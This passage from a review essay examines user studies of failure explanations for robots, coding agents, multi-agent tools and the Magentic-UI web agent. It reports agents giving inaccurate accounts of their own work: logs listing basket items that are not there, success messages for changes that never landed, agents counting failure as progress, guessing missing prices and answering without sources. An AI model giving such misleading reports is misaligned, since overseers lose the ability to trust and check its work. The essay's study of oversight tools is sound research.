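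The pattern is less clear for actions. Accuracy had no significant effect on how often people chose the best action or followed a recommendation. But people resolved the fewest failures in the "90% accurate" groups, and resolved more when the advice was wrong more often. Banerjee and colleagues interpret this as overtrust, in which people stop checking a system that is nearly always right. They may be right, but the effect was small, and the 80% and 90% groups received bad advice at the same points until the fifth action. Chance differences between groups of 20 seem at least as plausible an explanation.

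The researchers recommend showing operators both a diagnosis and a recommended action, partly because the dip at 90% did not seem to occur in the groups that had both. This evidence is weak because their statistical model left out any interaction between the kind of advice and its accuracy, so they never tested whether a diagnosis protects people from a bad recommendation. The study design couldn't show this properly either, because when participants had both kinds of advice, both were wrong on the same steps. Nobody saw a correct diagnosis next to a wrong recommendation, which is when a diagnosis should help most, because the operator could notice that the two don't match.

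Bad advice was also fairly harmless in this apartment, because a poor recommendation used up only some of the many actions operators were allowed. The researchers also picked the wrong diagnoses at random, so some were probably easy to dismiss. A real diagnostic system's mistakes would tend to be more plausible.

In *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, 27 pilots flew 20 simulated approaches in which ice formed on the aircraft. One group had a status display that described the icing, another had a command display that showed them what to do, and a third had neither. Both displays helped when they were accurate. When the displays were inaccurate, pilots who had them did worse than those without, especially if they had a command display or the icing condition was unfamiliar. Sarter and colleagues concluded that status displays may be the better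 choice in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

This result is compatible with the advice for robot operators, even though the two seem opposed. Recommended actions can do the most good or the most harm, depending on whether they are right. In the apartment, they were mostly right, and mistakes had minor consequences.

### Fixing a failure without understanding it

People who received only recommended actions resolved more failures than people without advice, but their diagnoses were not clearly better. For a single failure, the fix may be all that matters, since someone waiting for the robot to bring a cup to the couch doesn't care whether the operator understood what went wrong.

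Knowing the cause matters more if the failure can happen again. Suppose the objects are on the dining table but the robot's instructions still list them as on the counter. An operator who follows a recommendation to send the robot to the dining table will get the cup today. Tomorrow the robot will drive to the counter and call for help again, and this will continue until someone notices that the instructions are out of date. The experiment scored only the best next action, which in this case differs from the lasting repair of correcting the instructions.

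Understanding the cause can also help people learn. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment on nutrition decisions, in which people who saw an AI system's explanations without its recommendations learned more than people without AI support. People did not learn from recommendations that came after they had made their own decision. The benefit of explanations fits with Khanna and colleagues' finding that people who had once heard a full explanation later did better with the hard-to-reach shelf, though choosing food is very different from repairing robots.

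When a failure is unfamiliar, the system may have no remedy to recommend, and the operator then has to reason from the cause or from whatever evidence there is. The pilots' results suggest that unfamiliarity also makes bad advice harder to catch, because people have little knowledge of their own to check it against.

Experts may still benefit from a recommendation on top of the information behind it. Mastrianni and colleagues gave 35 clinicians 12 simulated cases of injured children and a limited time to decide whether each child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. The clinicians had no AI support in some cases, a synthesis of the patient's information in others, and both the synthesis and a recommendation, which was occasionally wrong, in the rest. They made more correct decisions with the synthesis and recommendation than without support, and took no longer. The synthesis alone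 was not significantly better than no support, but it was also not significantly worse than the combination.

The recommendation came at the end of each case, when many clinicians had already formed a view. Some used it to check their decision, while others thought it lacked nuance or could bias them. This timing may have limited the harm from wrong recommendations, because clinicians who had already formed a view could compare the recommendation with it. In Banerjee and colleagues' study, by contrast, operators saw the suggestions before every choice.

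### Confidence and trust at a distance

An operator who cannot see the robot has few ways to check a diagnosis. The remote inspection study by Robb and colleagues shows how explanations affect confidence and trust in that situation, but all of its explanations were true. The researchers created a taxonomy of faults for a remote robot and wrote their messages with input from the energy company TotalEnergies. The simulated robot's failed missions showed faults from this taxonomy, such as a low battery.

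Both messages that included the cause made people more confident, and so did the history without the cause, although it did not make them more accurate. Only the bare action report left confidence roughly unchanged. An operator's confidence is therefore a poor test of whether they have found the fault. Someone who reads a detailed history that ends in the wrong cause might well feel just as sure, but the study did not include that case.

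Trust followed a slightly different pattern. On a seven-item questionnaire after the last video, people who had read both the history and the cause trusted the robot most, and significantly more than those who had read the control message or the bare action report. People who had read the cause without the history did not differ significantly from either of the latter two groups. Robb and colleagues conclude that explanations can help rebuild trust after an error. Their data don't quite show this, because the researchers measured trust only once and so could not observe it fall and recover.

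Offering several possible diagnoses can be less misleading than offering one. Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues, in *Explainable Autonomy*, tested explanations of unmanned vehicles' behaviour with operators and found that giving several possible reasons in terse wording worked best. If a message lists a low battery and a blocked path as possible causes, the operator can check both before sending anyone out to the robot. This helps only if the true cause is on the list. In Banerjee and colleagues' experiment, all three diagnoses were wrong on the steps with bad advice.

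### How often a diagnosis has to be right

Whether to show an imperfect diagnosis depends on how much a correct one helps, how much a wrong one hurts and how often each occurs. A simple calculation puts these together. Let *b* be the share of failures for which people choose the right remedy without a diagnosis, *c* the share when they have a correct diagnosis, and *w* the share when they have a wrong one. If the diagnosis is correct with probability *p*, people will choose the right remedy at an average rate of

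*pc* + (1 − *p*)*w*.

The diagnosis helps if this is greater than *b*. Provided that *c* is greater than *w*, that means

*p* > (*b* − *w*) / (*c* − *w*).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people are right 50% of the time unaided, 80% with a correct diagnosis and 30% with a wrong one. The threshold accuracy, above which the system helps, is (0.5 − 0.3) / (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.4. A system that is right 80% of the time would raise their success rate from 50% to 70%, while one that is right 20% of the time would lower it to 40%.

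A threshold of 40% sounds easy to meet, but it moves a lot when the assumptions change:

| Change to the illustration | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| People are right 70% of the time unaided | 80% |
| People with a wrong diagnosis are right only 10% of the time | 57% |
| People spot half of the wrong diagnoses and ignore them | 25% |
| A failed repair after a wrong diagnosis does as much harm as a successful repair does good | 75% |

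A higher cost of failure, as in the last row, does not by itself raise the threshold. If every failed repair costs the same, whatever led to it, a higher cost widens the gap between *b* and *w* and the gap between *c* and *w* by the same factor, so the threshold stays at 40%. The threshold rises when a wrong diagnosis leads to worse mistakes than people would make on their own, which seems likely in practice. An operator who has no idea why a robot stopped will probably restart it or ask a colleague, while one who is wrongly told that its arm motor has burned out may take it out of service and order a new motor.

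Suppose a successful repair counts as +1, an ordinary failed attempt as 0, and a failed attempt after a wrong diagnosis as −1. People with a wrong diagnosis succeed 30% of the time and do harm 70% of the time, so their average result is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. With −0.4 in place of *w*, the threshold becomes (0.5 + 0.4) / (0.8 + 0.4) = 0.75. Because the harm counts only when the diagnosis is wrong, the diagnosis has to be right more often to be worth showing.

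*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* cites earlier studies in which people kept relying on diagnostic automation that was less than about 75% reliable, even when they would have done better to ignore it. The reliability at which automation starts to help depends on how well people perform without it, so 75% should not serve as a universal threshold.

The calculation also leaves out the effort of deciding whether to believe the diagnosis. *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (Lehner, Mullin and Cohen, 2013) gives an example in which an aid is right 70% of the time and a person working alone is right 60% of the time. The person considers each piece of advice and accepts half of it, but can't tell good advice from bad. Considering the advice leaves less time to solve the problem, so when they reject it they are right only 40% of the time.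 Their overall success rate is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 55%, which is lower than if they always ignored the aid (60%) or always followed it (70%).

Some ability to recognize bad advice improves this. A person who accepts 70% of the correct advice and 30% of the wrong advice reaches 66%, which is better than working alone but still below the 70% they would get by accepting everything. A more discerning person does better with the aid than either does alone. With an aid that is right only 55% of the time, someone who accepts 90% of the correct advice and 10% of the wrong advice reaches 68%.

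People who know their own limits can also do better than the aid alone, without judging its advice. Lehner and colleagues consider a person who can predict with 70% accuracy whether they would solve a problem unaided, and who uses the aid, which is right 70% of the time, only when they expect to fail. This person is right 74% of the time.

Lehner and colleagues suggest helping users judge when to ignore an aid by teaching them roughly how it works, or by having it flag cases in which its advice is unreliable, such as when a lot of data is missing. For a remote robot, a message could give "low battery" as the likely cause but add that the last battery reading is 40 minutes old.

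## Failure reports for coding agents compared with raw logs

A coding agent writes a program, runs it, reads any error messages and tries again. Its trace is mostly text, so a user, unlike a remote robot's operator, can in principle read everything that happened, but the trace is often far too long. *From Watching to Steering*, by Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026), includes interviews with 12 experienced users of coding agents, who complained that agents report errors but rarely explain what caused them. Stating the cause can spare users a search through the log. In *AgentFixer* (2026), a diagnostic tool found in a 200 MB log that two agents had failed to add up the cost of an Amazon cart because they lacked the tools to do so.

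In *XAI for Coding Agent Failures*, Joshi (2026) built a system that turns a failed run into a report, and tested whether people understood the failure better from the report than from the raw trace.

### From 32 failures to a report

Joshi first needed some failures. The agent used the language model GPT-4 and worked on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems that each ask for a single function. Joshi varied how many attempts the agent could make (1, 2, 5 or 10), how detailed its instructions were, which tools it had and how hard the problem was. Of 87 runs, 32 failed, and Joshi sorted these into five categories:

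| Category | What went wrong | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative refinement | The agent reached its limit on attempts without making progress | 18 |
| Understanding | It misunderstood the problem | 9 |
| Code generation | It wrote code with faulty logic | 2 |
| Testing | It did not run validation tests | 2 |
| Planning | It broke the problem down incorrectly | 1 |

The largest category is closer to an action report than to a diagnosis. An agent that runs out of attempts may have been one correction away from success, in which case a higher limit would help, or it may have been going in circles, in which case it would not. Joshi also created some of these failures by allowing only one or two attempts, and notes that such limits stopped agents whose initial approach was sound. (Elsewhere the paper puts planning failures at 43.8% of the total, which contradicts the single case in its own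 taxonomy.)

Next, a program extracts features from the trace, such as the error messages and the number of attempts. GPT-4.1 then assigns the failure to a category and gives its reasoning and a confidence score.

The system then writes a report with three main parts. A flow diagram shows the agent's steps in order and highlights where the run failed. A written explanation by GPT-4 gives the root cause and how it led to the failure. It takes the run's settings into account so that readers can tell whether the agent was weak or badly configured. The recommendations start with the smallest change that would have made the run succeed, followed by immediate fixes, such as clearer instructions, and longer-term ones, such as further training of the model.

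### One failure as a log and as a stated cause

A case from Yan and colleagues shows how helpful it can be to state the cause of a failure as well as list the errors. They built VibeTrace, a tool that diagrams runs of the coding agent OpenCode. One user asked the agent to compare two ways of building a chat application's interface and present the results as a web page. The agent did the research but never produced the page.

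| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Errors in the trace | Web search: rate limit reached. Shell command: argument list too long. Write tool: invalid call. |
| Root cause | The agent had no tool for writing files. It tried to save its notes by putting the whole text into one shell command, which was too long, and then called a write tool that it did not have. |
| Recommended fix | Give the agent write access. |

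The rate limit did not affect the outcome, because the agent's later searches worked. But anyone who reads the log from the top sees this error first and may waste time on it. The shell error suggests shortening the command, which might have saved the notes but would have left the agent without its tool. VibeTrace marked all three errors in red, and the user opened them one by one, but he learned how they were related from a summary at the end of the run.

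Joshi's taxonomy has no category for a missing tool, even though Joshi deliberately restricted the tools in some runs. The classifier would have to put this failure in another category, perhaps iterative refinement. GPT-4 could still mention the missing tool in its written explanation, since it also uses the details of the run, but it would start from the wrong category.

### What 20 readers understood

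Joshi recruited ten software developers with up to five years of experience and ten people in non-technical jobs such as product management and design. Each participant saw one failure as the full raw trace, another as the trace plus an explanation from a general-purpose chat model, and a third as the structured report. Participants chose the chat model themselves and asked it why the agent had failed and how to fix it. Participants named the cause and proposed a fix, and two expert reviewers rated each fix for correctness and completeness.

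| Measure | Participants | Raw trace | General model | Structured report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes to understand the failure | Technical | 8.4 | 5.2 | 3.0 |
| | Non-technical | 12.8 | 7.1 | 4.2 |
| Accuracy on the root cause | Technical | 42% | 68% | 89% |
| | Non-technical | 18% | 52% | 76% |
| Quality of the proposed fix (1–5) | Technical | 2.6 | 3.4 | 4.3 |
| | Non-technical | 1.4 | 2.8 | 3.8 |
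| Confidence (1–7) | Technical | 3.2 | 4.8 | 6.1 |
| | Non-technical | 2.1 | 4.2 | 5.6 |

The structured report did better than both the raw trace and the chat model's explanation on every measure (p < 0.01). With the report, technical participants understood the failure 2.8 times faster than with the raw trace, and non-technical participants 3.0 times faster. Non-technical participants with the report also outperformed developers with the raw trace. Those with the chat model's explanation did slightly better than these developers on causes and fixes.

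The paper's abstract claims 73% higher accuracy in proposing correct fixes with the report, but the results contain no count of correct fixes, only the reviewers' ratings. With the report, those ratings were 65% higher than with the raw trace for technical participants and 171% higher for non-technical ones, so the 73% doesn't follow from them. Joshi doesn't describe any test in which the agent ran again with a proposed fix.

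The accuracy scoring must have given partial credit, but the paper doesn't explain how. Each person saw only one failure in each form, so if answers were simply right or wrong, ten people could average 40% or 50% but not 42%. The standard deviation would also be close to 50 percentage points, whereas Joshi reports 15. If the markers compared answers with the taxonomy, people who had just read a report based on it had an advantage because they could use the same terms in their answers.

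Finally, the three failures differed in category and difficulty. Joshi randomized the order of the three forms but doesn't report rotating the failures among them. If the report happened to come with the easier failures, it would look better than it is.

### Separating the cause from the diagram and the remedy

Even if the gains are as large as they look, it is unclear how much of them came from stating the cause, because the report also included a diagram and a recommended fix.

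Comparing the report with the general model doesn't solve this, because participants had asked that model for a cause and a fix too. The report's lead must come from something else, such as the diagram, the consistent layout or better content. Comparing the general model with the raw trace comes closer to measuring the value of a written explanation. With the model, accuracy on the cause was 26 percentage points higher for technical participants and 34 points higher for non-technical ones. But the model's explanation also came with a suggested fix, and Joshi doesn't report how often the chat models were right.

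Participants gave much of the credit to the other parts of the report. In interviews, 18 of the 20 mentioned the diagram as very helpful or essential, and many named the recommendations as the most valuable feature. The ratings of fixes are especially hard to interpret because the reviewers noted that the recommendations had directly informed participants' proposals. A participant could have copied a good fix without understanding the failure. Similarly, the robot operators who received only recommended actions resolved more failures without clearly diagnosing them better.

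A diagram can help a lot without an added diagnosis. Yan and colleagues gave 20 people ten multiple-choice questions about traces from real coding sessions, half of them shown as diagrams in VibeTrace and half as OpenCode's ordinary log. People answered 95% of questions correctly with the diagram and 76% with the log, and took 44.0 seconds per question instead of 99.7. The questions covered what the agent had done, where it had gone wrong and why. The reported averages combine all three types, so the diagram may have helped people find the failed step more than it helped them explain it. Still, a diagram alone could plausibly account for a good part of the speed gain in Joshi's study.

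*AgentStepper* (2026) tested a debugger that lets developers step through a coding agent's run. It shows each change to the code and summarizes every event in one sentence, so it resembles a well-organized action report. Of the 10 people who used the debugger, six correctly identified the bugs in the agents they examined, compared with 2 of 12 in the control group. In one case, a bug kept a code change from reaching the files even though the agent's tool had returned a success message. People could spot this by looking at the actual changes.

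The closest evidence on the effect of better wording without a diagram comes from ordinary programming errors. In *Beyond the Traceback*, Moraru, Biswas and Gadiraju (2026) gave 103 programmers one short faulty Python program each. Some saw Python's own error message, and others saw a version rewritten by a language model. One rewritten style briefly gave the likely cause and a hint, and the other explained more of the reasoning. Participants had up to three attempts to make the program pass hidden tests, a stricter measure than a reviewer's rating.

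People found the rewritten messages, especially the brief ones, easier to understand. But they didn't repair significantly more programs:

| Message | Less skilled programmers | More skilled programmers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python's own | 46% | 68% | 60% |
| Brief rewrite | 54% | 82% | 71% |
| Longer rewrite | 42% | 90% | 73% |

With about 35 people per message, the experiment could easily have missed a real improvement of 11 to 13 percentage points. Python's messages also tend to give the type of error and a line number, which leaves less for an explanation to add than a long agent trace does. In one of the four programs, Python's message pointed to the wrong line. Among the more skilled programmers, 2 of 6 repaired that program with Python's message and 9 of 11 with a rewritten one. The less skilled did equally badly with both (1 of 3 and 2 of 6). The groups are tiny, but the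 results fit the idea that stating the cause helps most when the original message is misleading, provided the reader knows enough to act on it.

### When the report names the wrong cause

Joshi's classifier chose the right category for 26 of the 32 failures, or 81% (the paper prints 82.1%). Always choosing the most common category, "reached the limit on attempts", would have scored 56%. Joshi tested the classifier on the same failures that had produced the taxonomy, so the categories covered every failure in the test, and the classifier would probably do worse on new ones.

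The classifier was more accurate when it was more confident. It was right in 19 of the 21 cases where its confidence exceeded 80%, and in 7 of the other 11. If a person had checked those 11, only two wrong categories would have gone unnoticed. The mistakes mostly involved runs in which several things had gone wrong at once, and Joshi acknowledges that the system sometimes reduced such failures to a single dominant cause.

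The paper doesn't report what readers did when the classifier was wrong, or whether the user study included any of the six failures it had misclassified. If it included none, the 89% accuracy of technical participants applies only to correct reports, and accuracy would be lower in actual use. Under the pessimistic assumption that a wrong category always leads the reader to the wrong cause, technical readers using a classifier that is right 81% of the time would find the cause in about 72% of failures (0.81 × 0.89). That is still far better than 42% with the raw trace, but only slightly better than 68% with a general model.

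By the same reasoning, if the classifier's accuracy dropped below about 76%, the report would do worse than the general model, and below about 47% it would do worse than the raw trace. Accuracy could fall close to the lower threshold on longer tasks. *TrajAudit* (2026) identified the exact step at fault only about half the time in coding runs on whole repositories, although finding one step among many is harder than choosing one of five categories. This calculation also ignores the time people lose on a wrong repair.

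That loss can be considerable. *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (2025) describes "hallucination loops", in which programmers debugging with a language model kept following its wrong advice with no prospect of success. A wrong failure report could mislead its readers in the same way, although the programmers in that study were not reading reports on failed agents. Joshi's participants in the general-model condition had one safeguard, because they could check the explanation against the raw trace.

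### Tools for people who build multi-agent systems

In a multi-agent system, several agents with different roles share a task, and one agent's mistake may only show up in another's work. For example, an agent that summarizes documents might leave out a key fact, and the agents that rewrite and format the text will then produce a polished page without it. Two tools from 2026 help developers trace such failures, but they differ in how much of the diagnosis they leave to the developer.

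*DiLLS* (Sheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that mostly organizes the evidence from a run. The tool presents the run at three levels: the overall plan, the actions within it, and the detailed log of each operation. It marks which actions failed or never started. It also prompts the agents to report things an ordinary log may lack, such as why they abandoned a plan and whether they were making progress. The researchers deliberately left people to interpret the failures, partly to reduce the risk of misleading them with an invented diagnosis.

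Twelve developers used DiLLS and a chronological log to examine failures by Magentic-One, a Microsoft system in which one agent directs others that browse the web, read files and write code. The system had given wrong answers to four research questions. Each developer spent up to 20 minutes on each of two cases, one with DiLLS and the other with the log. They reported an average of 3.67 failures with DiLLS and 2.25 with the log, and their confidence was also higher with DiLLS (4.50 compared with 3.42 on a five-point scale). Both differences were significant (p < 0.05).

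More reported failures do not necessarily mean more correct ones. Sheng and colleagues had no list of true failures to check the answers against, so they asked participants to support each answer with evidence from the run. They also checked how often all three people who examined a case under the same condition found the same failure. This happened in 58% of cases with DiLLS, compared with 20% with the log, which suggests that many of the failures were real. But DiLLS marks the same steps as failed for everyone, so people might have agreed because they were directed to the same steps.

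At least one participant questioned what the tool showed. She noticed that under a new plan the agents had again found the address of the 2001 article and again failed to extract the information they needed, yet had counted this as progress. She checked the log and concluded that the agents were not using the results of earlier plans. The agents' mistaken view of their own work helped her diagnose the problem because she could compare it with what they had done.

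*XAgen* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) automates more of the judgement. The tool turns the log into a flowchart and lets people comment on each agent's output or edit that agent's instructions. A separate language model also assesses whether each output is good enough for the task's goal and gives a reason. One practitioner complained to the researchers that agents carry on "even though nothing went right". The model can catch such silent failures because it examines the output itself.

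Wang, Yin and colleagues had eight people from their own organization try XAgen on two deliberately flawed workflows. One produced a web page without its styling, and the other wrote a literature review with a table that listed little more than authors, years and links. Participants rated XAgen above a combination of raw logs and AgentOps, a commercial monitoring tool, and they liked the flowchart best. But the researchers collected only opinions and left measures such as the time to find an error and the accuracy of corrections to future work. The evidence for XAgen is therefore weaker than the evidence for DiLLS, which at least includes a count of reported failures.

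Some participants also copied text from the judge's reasons straight into the agents' instructions, and one found the judge's feedback sometimes more thorough than their own. Copying this text is a quick way to repair a workflow if the judge is right, but it also puts any mistake the judge made into the instructions for every later run.

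## A web-browsing agent that lists its actions, and the errors its users miss

Joshi's participants knew that the agent had failed. People who use an agent to look something up on the web usually get an answer whether or not the agent succeeded, and have to decide whether to believe it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people make that decision, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm who had some experience with agents.

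The agent was Magentic-UI, an open-source research prototype from Microsoft. Its lead agent plans the work and directs other agents that browse the web, run code and handle files. Magentic-UI builds on Magentic-One, the system whose wrong answers developers examined in the study by Sheng and colleagues.

In *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025), the user types a request and the agent replies with a plan, a short list of steps in plain sentences that the user can edit before accepting. While the agent works, one half of the screen lists its actions under each step of the plan. When the agent finishes a step, its actions collapse into a summary. The other half shows the live browser and a series of screenshots, and an icon beside an action opens the matching screenshot. The run ends with a final answer and a summary of how the agent reached it.

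This amounts to a long action report at several levels of detail, with the agent's reasons attached. Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026), in *HANSEL*, read 96 runs of a different browsing agent to see how much of each run a user would need to check the answer. The average run had 12.3 steps, of which only 3.1 mattered for this. The rest included loading a home page, retrying a blocked site and following a search that led nowhere.

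### Ten wrong answers about an aquarium

In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at the same time. It had to put a Hawaiian pizza in an online basket, save every tuna appetizer on a recipe site to a file, and work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Participants and the agent together got the pizza task wrong in 1 of 9 attempts, the recipe task in 5 of 10, and the aquarium task in 10 of 12. These counts exclude attempts that ran out of time or had technical problems.

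The aquarium question is simple arithmetic once the prices are known. The family has two adults and children aged five and two, and would visit four times in a year. If an adult ticket costs *a*, a youth ticket *y* and the annual passes *P* in total, and if the two-year-old gets in free, the family saves

4(2*a* + *y*) − *P*.

The most common mistake concerned *y*. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price, so it estimated one and continued. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of those three got the right answer.

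The others could easily have missed the error because the wrong total looks plausible. With invented prices of $40 for adults, $30 for the five-year-old and $300 for the passes, the family saves $140. An agent that guesses $24 for the youth ticket will report $116, because the guess is $6 too low and is counted four times. Four of the 12 participants said or showed that they checked only when something in the output looked wrong, which would not catch this error.

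The agent also made choices nobody had asked it to make. Ticket prices varied by day, and the three participants who noticed each wanted a different calculation: one wanted to use the average price, another the highest and the third only weekend prices. Washington residents pay less, but the agent assumed that the family lived elsewhere. Two participants discovered this, one because the agent happened to ask and the other by watching at the right moment, but the agent then failed to apply the resident price for either of them. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues did not count such default choices as errors unless the participant had specified something else, so their count of ten wrong answers is lenient to the agent.

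The one pizza failure shows a different weakness of action lists, which is that the list itself can be wrong. The participant had added garlic puffs and fries to the order. The participant read and believed the log, which recorded three items in the basket, but the basket in the browser held only two. The participant could have caught the error only by comparing the log with the browser.

Some users noticed a problem but accepted the result. One saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's own website and said that this rather defeated the point, but still trusted the answer. Another got five of the six tuna recipes and considered that "probably good enough". Accepting five recipes seems sensible for someone planning dinner, so a researcher's count of errors will not always match what users would call a failure.

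Mozannar and colleagues report that, in what appear to be the same sessions, the interface scored 74.58 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, and 11 of the 12 participants did not find it unnecessarily complex. The ratings were good even though most of the aquarium answers were wrong. Participants were more critical in interviews. Several found the text and screenshots repetitive, and one said it was hard to follow a run again after missing part of it. Another said that watching the agent the whole time "defeats the whole purpose".

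### A sensible process with a wrong result

For the second study, the researchers designed three shorter displays to replace the long list. They recruited 12 people, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, and asked them to imagine returning to a task that the agent had finished. Participants judged whether the agent's answer was correct, but could also say they had too little information to tell.

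The flowchart shows the main actions as boxes joined by arrows. The citation display is a short written justification in which phrases link to screenshots. The specification display omits the process and has two lists. The first is a checklist of requirements that a correct answer must meet. A search for a Friday train ticket, for example, has to cover Friday, so this kind of checklist might have exposed the mistake of the agent that booked Saturday 13 March. The second lists assumptions, which are choices that affect the answer but are hard to foresee, such as pricing a museum membership without guests.

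Each display came with three tasks, and the agent had got two of them wrong. The full Magentic-UI trace was always available beside the display.

| Display | Right about wrong answers | Right about correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 (92%) | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 (83%) | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 (100%) | 8.7 minutes |

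People who accepted a wrong answer most often said they did so because the agent's approach seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable" and that they might have done the same.

One task shows why a sensible process is a poor test of whether the answer is right. The agent was asked which Ted Danson series, among those with more than one season and available on Amazon Prime Video, has the worst rating on the review site Rotten Tomatoes. It answered *Mr. Mayor*, but the right answer was *CSI: Cyber*. A sensible plan would be to list Danson's series, look up their ratings and check which ones Amazon offers. A summary of that plan would read the same even if the agent overlooked a series or misread a rating. Reviewing the process can expose a bad plan or a missing step, and some participants did catch such errors. It does little to expose mistakes in carrying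 out a good plan, and a flowchart leaves out most of the detail that would reveal them.

The mere presence of evidence had a similar effect. Some participants accepted a wrong answer because every criterion they could think of had a screenshot. When several screenshots supported one point, participants did not always open them all.

The ranking of the three displays is much less certain than the explanations people gave. Each display had its own tasks, so the specification may have come with errors that were easier to spot. The marking also differed, because the researchers accepted "insufficient information" as a correct reply where the evidence was thin. That applied to both wrong answers shown with citations, but to only one of the two shown with each of the other displays. Even if all the tasks had been equally hard and every reply independent, a gap as large as 9 versus 15 out of 23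 would arise by chance about one time in seven.

People also took over two minutes longer with the specification than with the other displays. They turned to the full trace eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citations. Some found the specification confusing because it was so detached from what the agent had done, and that confusion may have led them to look at the details where the errors were. If so, a less confusing version could lose some of the benefit.

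None of the displays made checking quick. Before each task, participants estimated how long it would take them to do by hand, and the average estimates for the three sets of tasks ranged from 7.1 to 7.7 minutes. Reviewing the agent's work took about as long. The comparison is rough because participants were thinking aloud as they reviewed and the scale for their estimates stopped at "10+", but a user who carefully checks answers like these may save very little time by delegating the task.

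Overall, participants preferred the specification and the citations, and ranked the full trace last. But the eight people who also ranked the displays by how well they would help with checking put the full trace first on average. They apparently disliked reading it but believed they needed it for checking.

### What the agent assumed and what it could not find

Participants praised the assumptions more than any other part of the specification. A list of actions records what the agent did but not the alternatives. One participant liked that the assumptions revealed which other options were possible. Another ranked the specification first because it showed what the agent "seemed to be unable to find", while the other two displays made the agent seem more confident than was justified.

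When asked for gyms within 200 metres of Tompkins Square Park in New York with classes before 7 a.m., the agent answered that there were none, but there were three. Users should respond differently to "No such gym exists" and "I found no timetable", because the second gives them a reason to phone the gyms. Zhang and colleagues also describe an agent that named the wheelchair-accessible bar nearest to a museum in Philadelphia without looking up the answer on any page. Their tool shows the web pages behind an answer, so it would have shown none here, and a user could hardly miss that.

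Other researchers have found the same gap in displays of steps. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026), users liked following an agent's work step by step but complained that its explanations left out why it had picked one option over others. In *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*, Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues (2024) put editable assumptions next to the code at each step of a data analysis, so that users could correct them as the work went on. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) instead proposes showing people the alternatives after the run, so that they can pick the outcome that suits them without being interrupted during it.

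A stated assumption resembles the most successful robot message in the study by LeMasurier and colleagues, which named an assumption that no longer held. But the robot had checked its assumption and found it false, while the web agent has no information about whether the family lives in Washington. It can only state its assumption and leave the check to someone who knows.

### The same errors missed, with more confidence

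In the third study, the researchers built the specification into the full trace and compared this version with the ordinary trace. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with each interface. Half of the answers were wrong. The researchers rotated the tasks between the interfaces, which removed the main weakness of the second study. Participants could use the web freely and had a soft limit of five minutes per answer.

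The comparison interface reproduced Magentic-UI's action text, summaries and screenshots, with a magnifying glass for enlarging the screenshots. The new interface added a short summary of the agent's path and lists of requirements and assumptions. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a red cross if something contradicted it, or a yellow question mark if the agent had not found out whether it was met. Clicking a requirement or assumption took the user to the relevant passage of the trace and highlighted the evidence in the screenshot.

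The researchers wrote these lists by hand from the agent's own record, a common way to test a design before building it. Where the record wrongly listed a requirement as met, they gave that requirement a green tick, as an automatic system working from the same record might well do.

| Measure | Ordinary trace | New interface | Hedges' *g* | 95% interval for *g* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
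| Seconds taken, when people caught an error | 271 | 230 | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence (1–7), all answers | 4.17 | 4.60 | 0.56 | −1.19 to 2.51 |
| Confidence (1–7), when people missed an error | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

Hedges' *g* expresses the difference between two averages in units of the spread of individual results, so effects on seconds can be compared with effects on a seven-point scale. People who caught an error did so 41 seconds faster with the new interface. The times in each group had a standard deviation of about 62 seconds, so the difference is about 0.67 standard deviations. A small correction reduces this figure to 0.65, because such ratios tend to be too large in small samples. The sign of *g* is negative because the time fell. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

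Accuracy rose slightly because people rejected fewer correct answers, not because they caught more errors. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, but rejected two of the 24 correct answers with the ordinary trace and none with the new interface. In the terms of the train example, overreliance was 46% with both interfaces, and needless intervention fell from 8% to zero.

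The confidence ratings are more worrying. With the ordinary trace, users who accepted a correct answer rated their confidence at 5.05 on average, and those who accepted a wrong one rated it at 3.64, so a user who felt unsure had good reason to check again. With the new interface, the averages were 4.71 and 4.82, which means users were about as confident in the wrong answers they accepted as in the correct ones.

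Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks contributed. Participants also tended to check what was easy to check. For instance, nine went over calculations, and some of them then missed an error elsewhere. One participant concluded that the result must be correct because the planning steps, requirements and assumptions all made sense.

Several of the errors were also omissions, which no tick or highlight could reveal. The agent reported that no film with the actress Isabelle Adjani met one question's criteria, although *Nosferatu the Vampyre* did. On another question, it named one member of Apple's board when it should have named three. To detect such an omission, the user has to know what the agent never looked at. Every participant felt on at least one task that the agent had not searched thoroughly enough, and one said, "I can only check like certain facts if they're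 right or wrong."

Several participants said that the assumptions would be more useful in daily life than in the study, which makes sense because the study's tasks belonged to other people. Someone who lives in Seattle would notice the mistake at once if they read that the agent had assumed an out-of-state family.

### What twelve people can and cannot show

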